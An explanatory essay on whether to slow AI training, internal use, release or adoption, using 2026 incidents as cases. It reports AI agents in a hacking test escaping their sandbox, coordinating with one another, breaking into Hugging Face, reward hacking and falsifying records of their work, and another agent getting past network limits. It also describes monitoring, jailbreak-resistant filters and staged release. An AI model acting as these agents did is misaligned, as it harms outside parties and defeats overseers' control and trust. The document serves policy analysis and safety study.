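# Slowing AI development or slowing AI deployment: which limits fit which risks

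## What can be slowed, and which risks slowing is meant to reduce

Pacing artificial intelligence (AI) means deliberately slowing some part of the process that takes a new AI system from training to everyday use. In early June 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, called for slowing or suspending development. In late July, Sam Altman, chief executive of ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, said that developers might have to slow down voluntarily to give society a chance to catch up. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay titled *We Must Pace the Frontier* (the frontier being the most capable current models). Altman and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI makes the Grok models, endorsed it the same day. According to *Elon Musk, Sam Altman say they agree with Anthropic CEO* (2026), an AFP report carried by Khaleej Times, more than 1,000 employees of leading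 AI companies had also signed a petition asking the US government to help "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

People who call for slowing AI often mean different things by it. Companies and governments could slow the training of stronger models, their use inside the companies that build them, their release to the public, or their adoption by firms and people. A common claim is that slower release and adoption mainly help with misuse, job losses and social adaptation, while slower development mainly helps with AI systems that pursue their own aims and escape control. Whether this is true depends on the stage at which each harm begins, so it helps to follow a single model from training to adoption.

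### From training to adoption

Developers first train a model on a vast body of text and then refine it, often by reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good results on tasks. A training limit delays, caps or sets conditions on the computation that produces a stronger model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), gains in capability increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after the initial training. This makes training limits harder to write, because a cap that counted only the initial run would miss a growing share of the progress. OpenAI limited its own training in the summer of 2026, when it suspended reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it intended to release, according to Qazinform's *Musk, Altman back proposal to slow frontier AI development*.

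A developer's own staff use a new model long before customers do, having it write code, run experiments and take tests. The use that matters most for pacing is automated AI research, in which AI systems design, train and test new AI systems. If each generation of models builds a more capable one, the process becomes recursive self-improvement. An internal-use limit is a delay, cap or condition on what a company may do with its own newest models. Such a limit can be mild. After the same summer's trouble, for example, OpenAI let its models keep working but isolated its research workloads more tightly, added network controls and expanded its monitoring for unauthorized activity.

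Release makes the model available outside the company, whether to a few selected customers or to everyone who pays. The developer may also publish an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, but it cannot then take the release back. A release limit delays release, caps it or sets conditions on it. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* cites a Wall Street Journal report that the White House asked Anthropic not to widen access to Claude Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities. The White House seems to have acted partly out of fear that those abilities would reach people who would misuse them. It also worried that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve both more customers and the government, which has little to do with safety.

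Adoption is the last stage and has its own pace. According to Bengio and colleagues, at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week. In some countries more than half the population uses them, but across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America the share is probably still below 10%. An adoption limit is a rule that slows the use of available AI by employers, services or the public, or sets conditions on it.

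In ordinary speech, a company deploys a model when it sells it. But a company can also deploy its newest model internally, setting thousands of copies to work on its own code without anyone outside knowing. *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, an essay on Windows on Theory, counts the use of AI in AI research as a "high-stakes deployment". Unless a call to slow deployment includes this internal use, it leaves out the activity that could most speed up the next model.

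Company rules have had the same gap. In September 2026, Altman said that earlier safety frameworks dealt mainly with deploying completed models and that the industry now needs tools for the development stage, according to Hindustan Times' *Sam Altman reveals ‘two ways AI progress could go very badly’*. OpenAI has begun to prepare safety cases, structured arguments that an activity is acceptably safe, before some reinforcement-learning runs that it expects to raise a model's capabilities significantly.

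Capability pacing means slowing the development of more capable models, both inside and outside companies. Deployment pacing means slowing the release of existing models to outsiders, or slowing their adoption. Deployment pacing does not cover a company's use of its own model, and limiting the use of that model to build the next one is a form of capability pacing.

### The harms in question

A threat model describes who or what causes a harm, by which steps, and with which capabilities. Bengio and colleagues sort the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and most of the harms that slowing is meant to reduce fit these categories.

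Misuse is harm that people cause deliberately with an AI system. The safety report's malicious use category covers criminal content such as scams and blackmail, influence and manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. The report classes loss of control as a malfunction, alongside ordinary unreliability. Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and that regaining control is very difficult or impossible. One possible cause is misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims that its developers or users did not intend. Misalignment does not always lead to loss of control, since operators may notice a misaligned model and switch it off.

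Systemic risks include labor-market effects and risks to human autonomy. Social disruption is a vaguer harm than job loss, and covers change that comes faster than schools, courts, families and welfare systems can adjust. The blog post *We Should Slow Down* (2026) predicts this kind of strain on social infrastructure that is "already quite fragile".

The usual form of the claim leaves out power concentration, in which one company, government or small group uses AI to gain a decisive advantage over others. The safety report gives it no chapter either, although India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, mentions it in a foreword. Altman ranks it with loss of control as one of the two major risks. According to the Windows on Theory essay, a few people with access to the most advanced models could gain strong advantages over everyone else, and a government staffed by AI systems that never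 leak, blow the whistle or resign would lose a check that human officials provide. Power concentration belongs on the list because a limit that keeps a model inside its company could make this risk worse.

### The claim and its reasoning

Slowing deployment can reduce the risks of fraud, bioterrorism and job loss from AI, because fraudsters, would-be bioterrorists and employers cannot use a model that its developer has held back. A misaligned model, however, can cause harm before release if it has a task, some tools and a way out of its test environment. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that during internal testing its agents, programs that carry out tasks without constant human supervision, had left an isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers store and share models and code. No rule about public release applied to that test. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone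 to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, later wrote that he thought no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to go on scaling at full speed for much longer.

Slowing capability development also works against misuse and job losses, because a model that nobody trains cannot help a criminal or take over a job. But it postpones everything good that the model would have done. On this reasoning, the sensible choice is the latest limit that still comes before the harm. For misuse and job losses, that is a limit on release or adoption, while misalignment requires an earlier one.

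Automated research strengthens the case for limiting development. A Windows on Theory essay considers a continuous line of AI systems, each helping to build and align the next. The essay argues that misalignment is unlikely to stay exactly constant along this line, so it will either grow or shrink. The essayist is optimistic that work and investment can make it shrink, and thinks present models show only "bounded misalignment", meaning that they misread tasks or cheat at them but do not covertly pursue unrelated goals, so AI monitors can still catch many of their failures. Others are less hopeful. In either case, the process runs inside the company, so keeping the models from customers does not in itself change whether misalignment grows or shrinks.

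Slowing deployment does less to prevent misuse than it seems to. An employee, a thief who copies the parameters, or a government with privileged access can misuse a model that the public never receives. The benefit of delay also depends on the follower lag, the time between a capability's first appearance in a leading model and its appearance in models that others control or can download. If a leading company holds a model back for d months, and an open-weight model with the same abilities appears after L months, the delay postpones public access to those abilities by the smaller of d and L. The Windows on Theory essay predicts that the steady advance of open models will make it impossible to block dangerous biological information forever. A limit on training would lengthen L if it bound every developer, but would leave L unchanged or shorten it if it bound only the leader.

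Misalignment risk can also depend on deployment. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before deployment. A misaligned model might then behave well in the laboratory and badly once it has many users and access to their systems. A slow, staged release would help to contain it.

Some people who ask for slower development also reject the pairing of limits with risks, at least implicitly. Attack of the Fanboy's *What Did Dario Amodei Say About Slowing Down AI Development?* quotes a message in which Amodei lists loss of control, the use of AI for cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and "serious economic disruption" together, then calls for slower improvement of capabilities. *We Should Slow Down* argues that AI itself should be slowed so that society can adapt, and attributes the hurry to market competition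 and to companies' need to pay off debts and justify their valuations.

The disagreement depends on how closely adoption follows capability. If commercial pressure turns each new ability into a widely used product within months, slowing capability may be the only practical way to slow its social effects. If adoption trails by decades, there is plenty of room for separate rules. A survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues suggests a long delay. The median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labor, which also requires economic deployment. The 69-year gap is hard to take at face value, because the RAND researchers who cite the survey warn that question wording alone can move such forecasts by ten to fifteen years, and both dates had moved earlier since the previous round.

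### Four questions for each measure

Four questions test the claim against actual measures and proposals.

1. Where in the chain does the harm arise? It may begin in training, in internal use, after release or through wide adoption, and one incident can have causes at several of these points.
2. Does the limit come between the cause and the harm? A ban on selling a model to the public does not restrain the model during an internal test. A cap on future training runs does not stop a criminal from using a model that is already on sale.
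3. What do people do with the time gained? Amodei thinks that an additional year or two could improve alignment, testing, interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model) and operational security. None of these retrains a worker who has lost a job. The Windows on Theory essay treats refusals to answer questions about biological weapons as a way to "buy time", and wants the time spent on early detection of viruses, rapid-response vaccines, protective equipment and the screening of DNA orders.
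4. What does the limit do to the other risks? A hospital or city hall that cannot afford a security team could use AI agents to install software updates and watch its network. A release limit that keeps hacking skill from attackers may also keep this help from the hospital. The same essay warns that restricting access to a trusted few can reduce misuse while it concentrates power.

### Three places to put the brake

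Amodei would slow the development of capabilities. Musk first replied "Dario is right", then added, in Outlook India's paraphrase, that research itself was unlikely to slow but that companies could choose to withhold new capabilities from the public. The paraphrase leaves it unclear whether he was recommending this or predicting it. Withholding capabilities fits his July 2026 proposal, reported by Fortune, that rival laboratories should review each other's models before release, with government as a last resort. He later repeated the proposal and said that China might agree to it, according to TRT Haber's *Elon Musk'tan yapay zeka tehdidine esprili yanıt*. In the same remarks he argued that a sufficiently advanced model could escape the restrictions on it. A review before release addresses that danger only if the model has not already escaped by the time of the review.

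The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, would do nearly the reverse of what Musk described. It would slow automated AI research and speed up the use of AI in the rest of the economy. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, leaned in a similar direction when he backed Amodei's independent auditors. The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* quotes him as saying that the benefits of AI must also spread faster across countries, communities and companies, and that a "handful of entities" must not control the technology. Musk's and the Institute's approaches would have very different effects on the concentration of power. Under Musk's, the companies' own staff would keep working with abilities that the public lacks, whereas the Institute's would give the public more use of existing models while the companies moved more slowly toward the next ones.

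### What should trigger a policy

In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) examine when to act, which is a separate question from where to put a limit. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as systems able to do most economically valuable work at or above human level. They also distinguish technical capability, operational deployment and the transformation of society, which forecasters tend to conflate. Language models drafted most of the text, and the researchers, who work at the policy institute RAND, directed, checked and revised it.

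They advise matching the timing of each policy to the relevant evidence. Safety and security measures should respond to new capabilities that change an existing risk, for example by shifting the balance between attackers and defenders in cybersecurity. Workforce policy can wait for observed market effects, such as displaced workers and changes in productivity. Investment in innovation should continue regardless of when people expect AGI.

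This agrees with the common claim about jobs but not about misuse. If a capability is the signal for security measures, work on defenses should start when a model with that capability exists, perhaps months before its release. The advice on jobs also carries a risk, because statistics on displaced workers arrive after the displacement. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", in which acting too early can entrench measures that do not work and waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed. Sarma and colleagues concede that if AGI comes within one to four years, as some leaders of AI companies expect, much of the preparation they describe may come too late.

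They also give examples of developments that should lead planners to rethink their assumptions, such as AI systems completing multiweek software projects on their own or substantially automating more than half of AI research. Outsiders can test the software skills of any model they can use, but only the companies can see how much of their research AI has taken over. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that a company may not want to share that figure while its competitors keep theirs private. They recommend that the laboratories start standardized internal monitoring now, because estimates that outsiders piece together from indirect signs would be far less reliable.

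## The Hugging Face break-in, a harm caused before release

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking a test of hacking skill. OpenAI had not released the model that did most of the damage and never planned to. The common claim implies that a limit on release would have been useless here and that an earlier limit would have worked. The details support the part about release, but slower training alone would probably have prevented less than the claim suggests.

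### The attack

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which each agent receives a program with a known weakness and must turn that weakness into a working attack. An agent proves it succeeded by retrieving a "flag", a piece of data that the target program protects. OpenAI describes the setup in a technical report from August 2026. The agents worked in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no direct access to the internet. OpenAI had switched off the filters that stop its commercial models from helping with dangerous hacking, to measure the models' full ability.

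The main outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, sent two staff members to OpenAI for a total of six days, along with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They found that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. On the evening of 8 July, one agent improvised a message board on an internal service the agents shared. By the end of 13 July, roughly 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files through it, and about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

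The agents divided up the work, and one sent out hundreds of assignments. Others recruited agents that had nearly used up their budgets to run experiments that would probably ruin the recruits' own tasks but give the rest useful information. METR thinks the group reached milestones a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached. If so, a safety test that examines one agent at a time will underestimate what a thousand of them can do together.

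By OpenAI's account, agents ran their own code on 41 of the workers that process datasets on Hugging Face's site and copied four private code repositories. They had administrator-level access to several clusters of servers less than 13 hours after they first ran code on a worker.

Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July and disclosed the intrusion three days later, when it still didn't know whose agents they were. It reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). It had reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, although its chief executive, Clement Delangue, later said he saw no malicious intent on OpenAI's part. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity in its own systems only on 19 July, six days after the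 attack ended. It found the link to Hugging Face the next day and went public on 21 July.

### What the agents were after

Many of the tasks were impossible. OpenAI later found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. These were 22% of the total but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An agent with an impossible task and a large budget kept looking for another way to get a passing score.

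Within hours of the board's start, agents worked out how to produce the correct flag without hacking their target. But they expected the automated scorer to read the record of their work and fail any agent that had obtained the flag the wrong way. METR concludes that the attack on Hugging Face was mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never set up a check on how agents obtained the flag, so they could have passed by submitting the one they already had.

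OpenAI instead says the agents looked for solutions online, a common form of reward hacking, in which a model finds an unintended way to earn a reward. The two explanations call for different fixes. If the agents were looking for answers, developers could protect future tests by keeping the answers out of reach. If they were trying to learn how the scorer worked, almost any automatically graded test with impossible tasks could set off a similar search.

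METR's explanation deserves more weight, since its investigators reviewed about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, to find out why the agents acted as they did. However, because there were so many transcripts, METR left much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack, and could not rule out that the model had misled it. OpenAI also set the dates that the investigation covered and could remove non-public information, although METR says that OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions without a note in the text.

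In their reasoning, agents acknowledged that the attack was unethical and outside their task. Yet of 533 agents that had been active on the board for some hours before the attack, more than 90% quickly joined in. METR attributes this to a general tendency to help other agents and to the agents expecting that the research into cheating would benefit many of them. About 7% of the transcripts also contained falsified records of what the agent had done. These were all small trials, and the reasoning METR saw was about fooling the scorer, never about fooling people.

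This fits the "bounded misalignment" that the Windows on Theory essay attributes to present models, but it still harmed a company that was not involved in the test.

### Warning signs from May to July

The problems had begun during training. On 12 May an agent that could not reach a file it needed left a note on the shared service: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found notes like this the next day and added their own. By 26 May some agents had reached the internet, and around that time an OpenAI team saw message board activity and forbidden internet access.

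OpenAI's later review suggests that training made the behavior worse. One agent, told to recreate a software library without seeing the original, found a way to read the original and copied it. It was rewarded, which made similar cheating more likely. Such cheating became more common over the training runs that led to the internal model. In the run that OpenAI examined, the overall rate of unauthorized communication between agents hardly changed, but serious cases, such as agents sharing prohibited data, rose sharply. METR did not investigate training, so OpenAI is the only source for these findings.

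On 27 June a security alert led staff to the message board, and the people on call advised that the test did not need to stop. On 4 July the agents' activity overloaded the shared service and took it down. OpenAI found that agents had gained administrator control of the service, fixed the weaknesses it knew about and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. The agents were back on the internet the next day. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incident response had not understood the significance of the message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these events as warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on, and OpenAI concedes that some of them could have triggered an earlier response.

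### Which limit would have prevented it

A limit on release would not have prevented the break-in. METR attributes about 95% of the agents in the attack to the internal model, which only a small number of OpenAI staff used. The other 5% or so ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale, but these copies were running inside OpenAI with their filters off, so keeping Sol from customers would not have kept it out of the test. A stricter release rule might have led to more tests of this kind, because OpenAI uses ExploitGym to decide which safeguards a model needs before release.

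The safeguards that come with release would have made the models less dangerous. OpenAI repeated the test with the instructions and software that surround the models in its commercial coding product. In these preliminary experiments, this setup could cut the rate at which the models compromised systems outside their task to less than 1% of its earlier level. On this test, at least, a model can therefore be safer as a released product than inside the laboratory that built it.

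Whether a training limit would have worked depends on its form. A cap on size would probably have missed the internal model, which was comparable in scale to Sol. A simple delay would have postponed the same test, unless OpenAI had used the time to repair its sandbox. A conditional limit, such as a rule that a training run must stop when cheating passes a set level, would have been more useful. But OpenAI discovered the rise in cheating only afterwards, by searching the records of millions of attempts, so the rule would have needed monitoring that OpenAI did not yet apply to this kind of work.

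Even without the internal model, some risk would have remained. A GPT-5.6 Sol agent repeated one of the successful attacks and ran code on a Hugging Face server. But that agent was copying a method others had found, and nobody knows whether Sol agents would have started an attack on their own.

The case for a slower pace in general is stronger, and Amodei has used the incident to argue for one. OpenAI had eight weeks between the first note and the attack, and spent them training and testing. After the shared service failed in early July, OpenAI had the hacking tests running again within about two days. A company under less pressure to produce the next model might have found out what its agents had been writing to each other before restarting the tests.

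Limits on internal use would have been the most direct protection, and OpenAI had clear opportunities to impose them. It could have stopped the test on 27 June or kept the tests closed after 5 July until it understood the message board. OpenAI has since installed monitoring that scans the models' reasoning and actions for signs of misbehavior. It estimates that this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. However, OpenAI was assessing its own fix in hindsight, and METR did not assess its safeguards.

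A limit on internal use has to include testing to cover this case. Proposals for such limits usually focus on using AI to build better AI, and these agents were not doing AI research. But a long halt to hacking tests would leave developers knowing less about misuse, because they run these tests with the filters off to learn what criminals might do with a model. OpenAI blocked ExploitGym on 20 July and did not automatically allow even lower-risk hacking tests to restart.

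### What OpenAI paused, and for how long

OpenAI first acted against the internal model. By 23 July it had reported that the whole family of models was shut down, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model and any models derived from it. It found and shut down one more saved version on 29 July.

A wider slowdown followed in August. OpenAI's two-week suspension of reinforcement learning on models meant for release became public on 18 August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI also held back its largest planned reinforcement-learning run and restarted it on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). OpenAI called the suspended training "deployment-focused", but the pause did not affect models already on sale.

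OpenAI combined its new network controls with closer supervision:

- It required high-risk agents to run in stronger sandboxes.
- It extended the monitoring of models' written reasoning to reinforcement-learning runs and tests. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity, whereas in June its staff let the test continue.
- It began to set levels of misbehavior at which it would intervene in a training run.

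On 20 September, 23 days after the largest run restarted, an agent in a training run got past network restrictions and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run. According to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), it then paused all other training, testing and use of its most capable models wherever they had access to tools. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which OpenAI's agents probed US government websites.

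This pause went further than the one in August because it covered internal use as well as training. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident that additional safeguards were in place. It is unclear whether it has since resumed.

The September escape shows that the July and August repairs had not closed every way out. But it did far less damage than the attack on Hugging Face, and OpenAI stopped the affected run, which may be partly due to the new monitoring. Two weeks was little time to rebuild a research network, and even less to change what the models had learned to do in training.

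### Other incidents in 2026

Other developers' models have misbehaved in tests too. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic traced the breaches to misconfigured tests dating back to April. One of the models published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. METR also notes that other companies' agents have improvised message boards, and refers to an incident report by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models.

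The institute has since tested GPT-6 Astra, the first model OpenAI rated Critical for hacking ability, in a complete simulation with OpenAI's filters off. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), a pre-release version attacked targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Test or training run | What happened | Had the developer released the model? |
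|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 19 July | Agents regained administrator control of a service inside OpenAI and spread to other internal systems | No. One of the models was an internal relative of GPT-6 Astra |
| Anthropic, disclosed 30 July | Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model breached three organizations | Not in every case, since one model was internal |
| OpenAI, 20 September | An agent got past network restrictions and questioned an outside chatbot | No, the model was still in training |
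| UK AI Security Institute, reported 28 September | GPT-6 Astra attacked simulated targets that were outside its task | No, the institute tested a version from before the release |

The institute's test differs from the other cases because it was designed so that nothing real could be harmed. The others show that this risk can begin before a model is released, but not that unreleased models misbehave more often than released ones, because developers give unreleased models the hardest tests, often with safeguards off, and examine the results closely.

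Anthropic's response resembled OpenAI's. In a post on 31 August, it said that it had paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks and halted external hacking tests.

### Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September OpenAI used a release limit against misalignment, a risk that doesn't depend on anyone misusing the model. It shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for public release in October, because in internal tests the model did not reliably stay within the scope OpenAI had authorized, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

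The decision protects customers and anyone whose systems their agents can reach. A user may give an agent access to email, company code or a bank account, and an agent that oversteps its instructions can do damage with any of these. A public release would also have multiplied the number of agents and the variety of their tasks. Commercial safeguards might have caught many failures, but even a low failure rate produces many incidents across millions of uses.

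It does much less for outsiders like Hugging Face. OpenAI has reportedly kept the base model, the version produced by initial training, for further training. Retraining may be the best way to correct the fault, but it means OpenAI will keep running versions of the model inside its own network. Whether those versions can reach anyone else depends on OpenAI's sandboxes, its monitoring and the terms on which it ends the September pause.

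GPT-6.1 Astra shows that limits on deployment can also reduce the risk from misalignment, which is commonly paired only with limits on development. An agent that exceeds its authority is dangerous both in the laboratory and in customers' hands. The release limit dealt only with use by customers, but they were by far the larger group of users.

### Restricting access instead of slowing development

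The *Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), published by the AI safety organization Apollo Research, argues that policymakers should concentrate on what AI systems can access, and need not wait for agreement on which capabilities are dangerous. It points out that researchers do not agree on which capabilities would let a system escape control, which smaller skills make up those capabilities, or at what level they become dangerous. Several modest abilities might also add up to a dangerous one. Until these questions are answered, it is hard to say where a capability-based limit should apply.

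They recommend three levers that policymakers can use now:

- The deployment context is the task an AI system has and the setting in which it works. A system that transcribes old military documents poses much less risk than one that helps to choose targets, though both work for an army.
- Affordances are the means a system has of affecting the world, such as internet access or the ability to run code. Operators should grant only those that the task requires.
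- Permissions are the actions that a system may take with those means. An assistant might be able to read a social media site, for example, but have no authority to post on it.

Stix and colleagues would also rule out some uses entirely, such as direct control of nuclear weapons. They count AI research as a high-stakes context, alongside the military and critical infrastructure, so their advice covers internal use as well as use by customers.

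The Hugging Face incident can support either side of the argument. It supports the *Playbook* because OpenAI had not restricted its agents as tightly as their tasks allowed. Many of them shared one login to a service, which made the message board possible. When OpenAI repaired its systems, it mostly did what the *Playbook* advises, removing shared access and denying high-risk agents any route to the internet. These measures required no agreement on what level of capability is dangerous, and OpenAI could have taken them without slowing any training run.

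The break-in counts against the *Playbook* because OpenAI had never given the agents the internet access that they used. The agents obtained it themselves, and after OpenAI closed the weaknesses it had found in early July, they found others in about two days. The sandbox was the kind of restriction that the *Playbook* recommends, but it failed to contain agents trained to persist and work together. Stix and colleagues had warned that much more advanced systems might get around such barriers in ways that nobody can predict, or persuade people to remove them.

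They also expect commercial incentives to add to the pressure, because an agent with more access is usually more useful. They argue that society will probably reach a "state of vulnerability" in time, in which capable systems have, or could obtain, enough access to cause a loss of control if something goes wrong. Either misalignment or an ordinary malfunction could be the trigger. They consider it implausible that society will avoid this state altogether, and call for lasting layers of oversight and emergency plans.

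This later part of their argument strengthens the case for slower development. If access restrictions work only up to some level of capability, slowing capability growth keeps them working for longer. A developer can rely on sandboxes without slowing down only if its security improves faster than its models' ability to defeat it. In July 2026, security at one of the best-funded AI companies had not improved fast enough.

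### How strong the evidence is for loss of control

The break-in was not loss of control in Bengio and colleagues' sense, because OpenAI could shut the models down and did so within days. Stix and colleagues would probably call it a "deviation", an event that causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain. They reserve "loss of control" for harm on a national scale or worse, but say that some deviations may be early warnings of it.

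*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, October 2026) reviews 19 studies for evidence on eight properties that could help an AI system escape control, including strategic deception, reward hacking, self-preservation and the ability to copy itself to other computers. Three of the reviewers judged whether each study measured what it claimed to, whether it covered the whole property and whether its results would hold outside the experiment.

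They rate loss of control "weakly plausible" and give six of the eight properties the same rating. The evidence on self-copying was contradictory. Evidence on situational awareness, a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, leaned against models having it, though more lenient scoring would reverse that result. No study scored well on whether its findings would hold in the real world, because most relied on artificial situations and some came close to telling the model to misbehave.

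Uuk and colleagues use "weakly plausible" to grade the evidence, and they state that it does not mean the risk is unlikely. They add that realistic experiments on the most dangerous properties may be impossible to run responsibly. They advise governments to keep investing in better tests, without dismissing the risk or drawing resources away from risks with stronger evidence.

Their review also covers only models available up to the middle of 2025, so it leaves out the events of July 2026. The Hugging Face incident provides some of the real-world evidence that the reviewers found missing. Nobody had told the agents to cheat, the systems they attacked were real, and the impossible tasks were an accident. The incident is therefore strong evidence of reward hacking outside the laboratory. It is also evidence of deception, though of an automated scorer and not of people. It provides much less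 evidence about the most feared scenario, in which a system seeks power and resists being switched off, because METR traced the agents' conduct to the pursuit of test scores. The attack lost momentum on 12 July as many of the test runs ended.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, draws a more urgent conclusion. Writing in a personal capacity on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, she calls the incident "a major warning shot" and says it might be the last. Her concern is consistent with the review's finding, because a single incident can show that a behavior is possible without showing how common it is or how much further it would go. METR did not investigate whether the agents would have done worse things under other conditions. The investigators could not use the internal model to find out either, because OpenAI had by then encrypted it and closed it even to its own researchers.

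## Delaying release of models that can hack, from Claude Mythos Preview to GPT-6 Astra

No criminal took part in the attack on Hugging Face, but criminals could do similar damage if they had a model with the same skills. That would be misuse, the kind of harm that the common claim says to address by limiting release. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each built a model with dangerous hacking abilities and kept those abilities from the general public. The delay gave defenders a useful head start, but it did less good than it could have because people fixed software flaws much more slowly than the models found them. By November, most of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to open-source projects still had no known patch.

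### Why defenders get the model first

Attackers and defenders look for the same software flaws. A defender who finds one can write a patch, a change to the code that removes it, while an attacker can write an exploit, a program that uses it to break in. A model that finds flaws easily therefore helps whichever side gets it first. In a staged release, the developer gives the model to defenders first so they can repair the flaws it finds. By the time the model is released to everyone, attackers should find far fewer flaws with it.

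A patch protects only the people who install it, and it can show attackers where the flaw was. Anthropic found in testing that Mythos needed 31 minutes to write an exploit for a publicly known flaw in the core of Windows, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Researchers usually wait 90 days after finding a flaw to publish it, or about 45 days after a patch if one comes out sooner, so that users have time to update.

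A staged release therefore has to last long enough for defenders to find a flaw, fix it and get the fix installed.

### Who received Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview to only about 50 organizations, under a program called Project Glasswing. It said the software industry needed time to prepare. Willison (2026) wrote in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing* that the restriction sounded necessary to him. The launch partners included Apple, Microsoft, Google, Cisco, JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Begins Project Glasswing to Hunt Software Flaws With AI*. Most of these organizations build software that many others depend on, so when one of them fixes a flaw, it can protect millions of people.

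In Anthropic's tests, Claude Mythos Preview found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, for 27 years, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos Preview with Cybersecurity Capabilities but Withholds Public Access* (2026). OpenBSD's developers have since patched it.

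Six weeks after the launch, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which runs a large share of the internet's infrastructure, had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla had found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it found in version 148 with an older Claude model. Anthropic withheld most of the details because publishing them would have helped attackers, but this prevented outsiders from checking the total.

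Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, which often depend on volunteers. The model found a flaw in wolfSSL, a security library that runs on billions of devices. The flaw would have let an attacker forge the certificates that prove a website is genuine, and so set up a convincing copy of a bank's site. The maintainers have patched it. Outside firms, and in a few cases Anthropic's own staff, checked 1,752 findings that the model had rated as serious. About 91% were real flaws, but only 62% were as severe as the model had estimated.

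On 2 June Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organizations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. For most partners, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

### What ended the restriction

Anthropic had tied public release to its own safeguards against misuse, and it did not wait for the repairs to finish. On 2 June, it wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built strong enough safeguards. On 9 June, nine weeks after the restricted launch, it released Claude Fable 5, a public model of the same class, and said that its safeguards were now strong enough. The US government and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had helped to test them, but Anthropic made the decision. A developer that wants to sell a model and also judges its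 safeguards has a conflict of interest, and the change within a week makes that conflict hard to ignore.

The main safeguard is a set of classifiers, separate AI systems that look for dangerous requests. When a classifier flags a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. The Glasswing partners received the same underlying model without the hacking filters, under the name Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic therefore ended the restriction on the model's other skills, such as ordinary programming, while reserving its hacking skills for approved defenders.

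The public model's safety now depended on the filters. Outside testers spent over 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets past a model's safeguards on a wide range of dangerous tasks, and found none. AISI made progress toward one in a short test. Anthropic thinks preventing every universal jailbreak is probably impossible, and aims to make them so slow and expensive that it can catch an attacker in time.

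### The US government's recall

On 12 June, three days after the release, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no quick way to check nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

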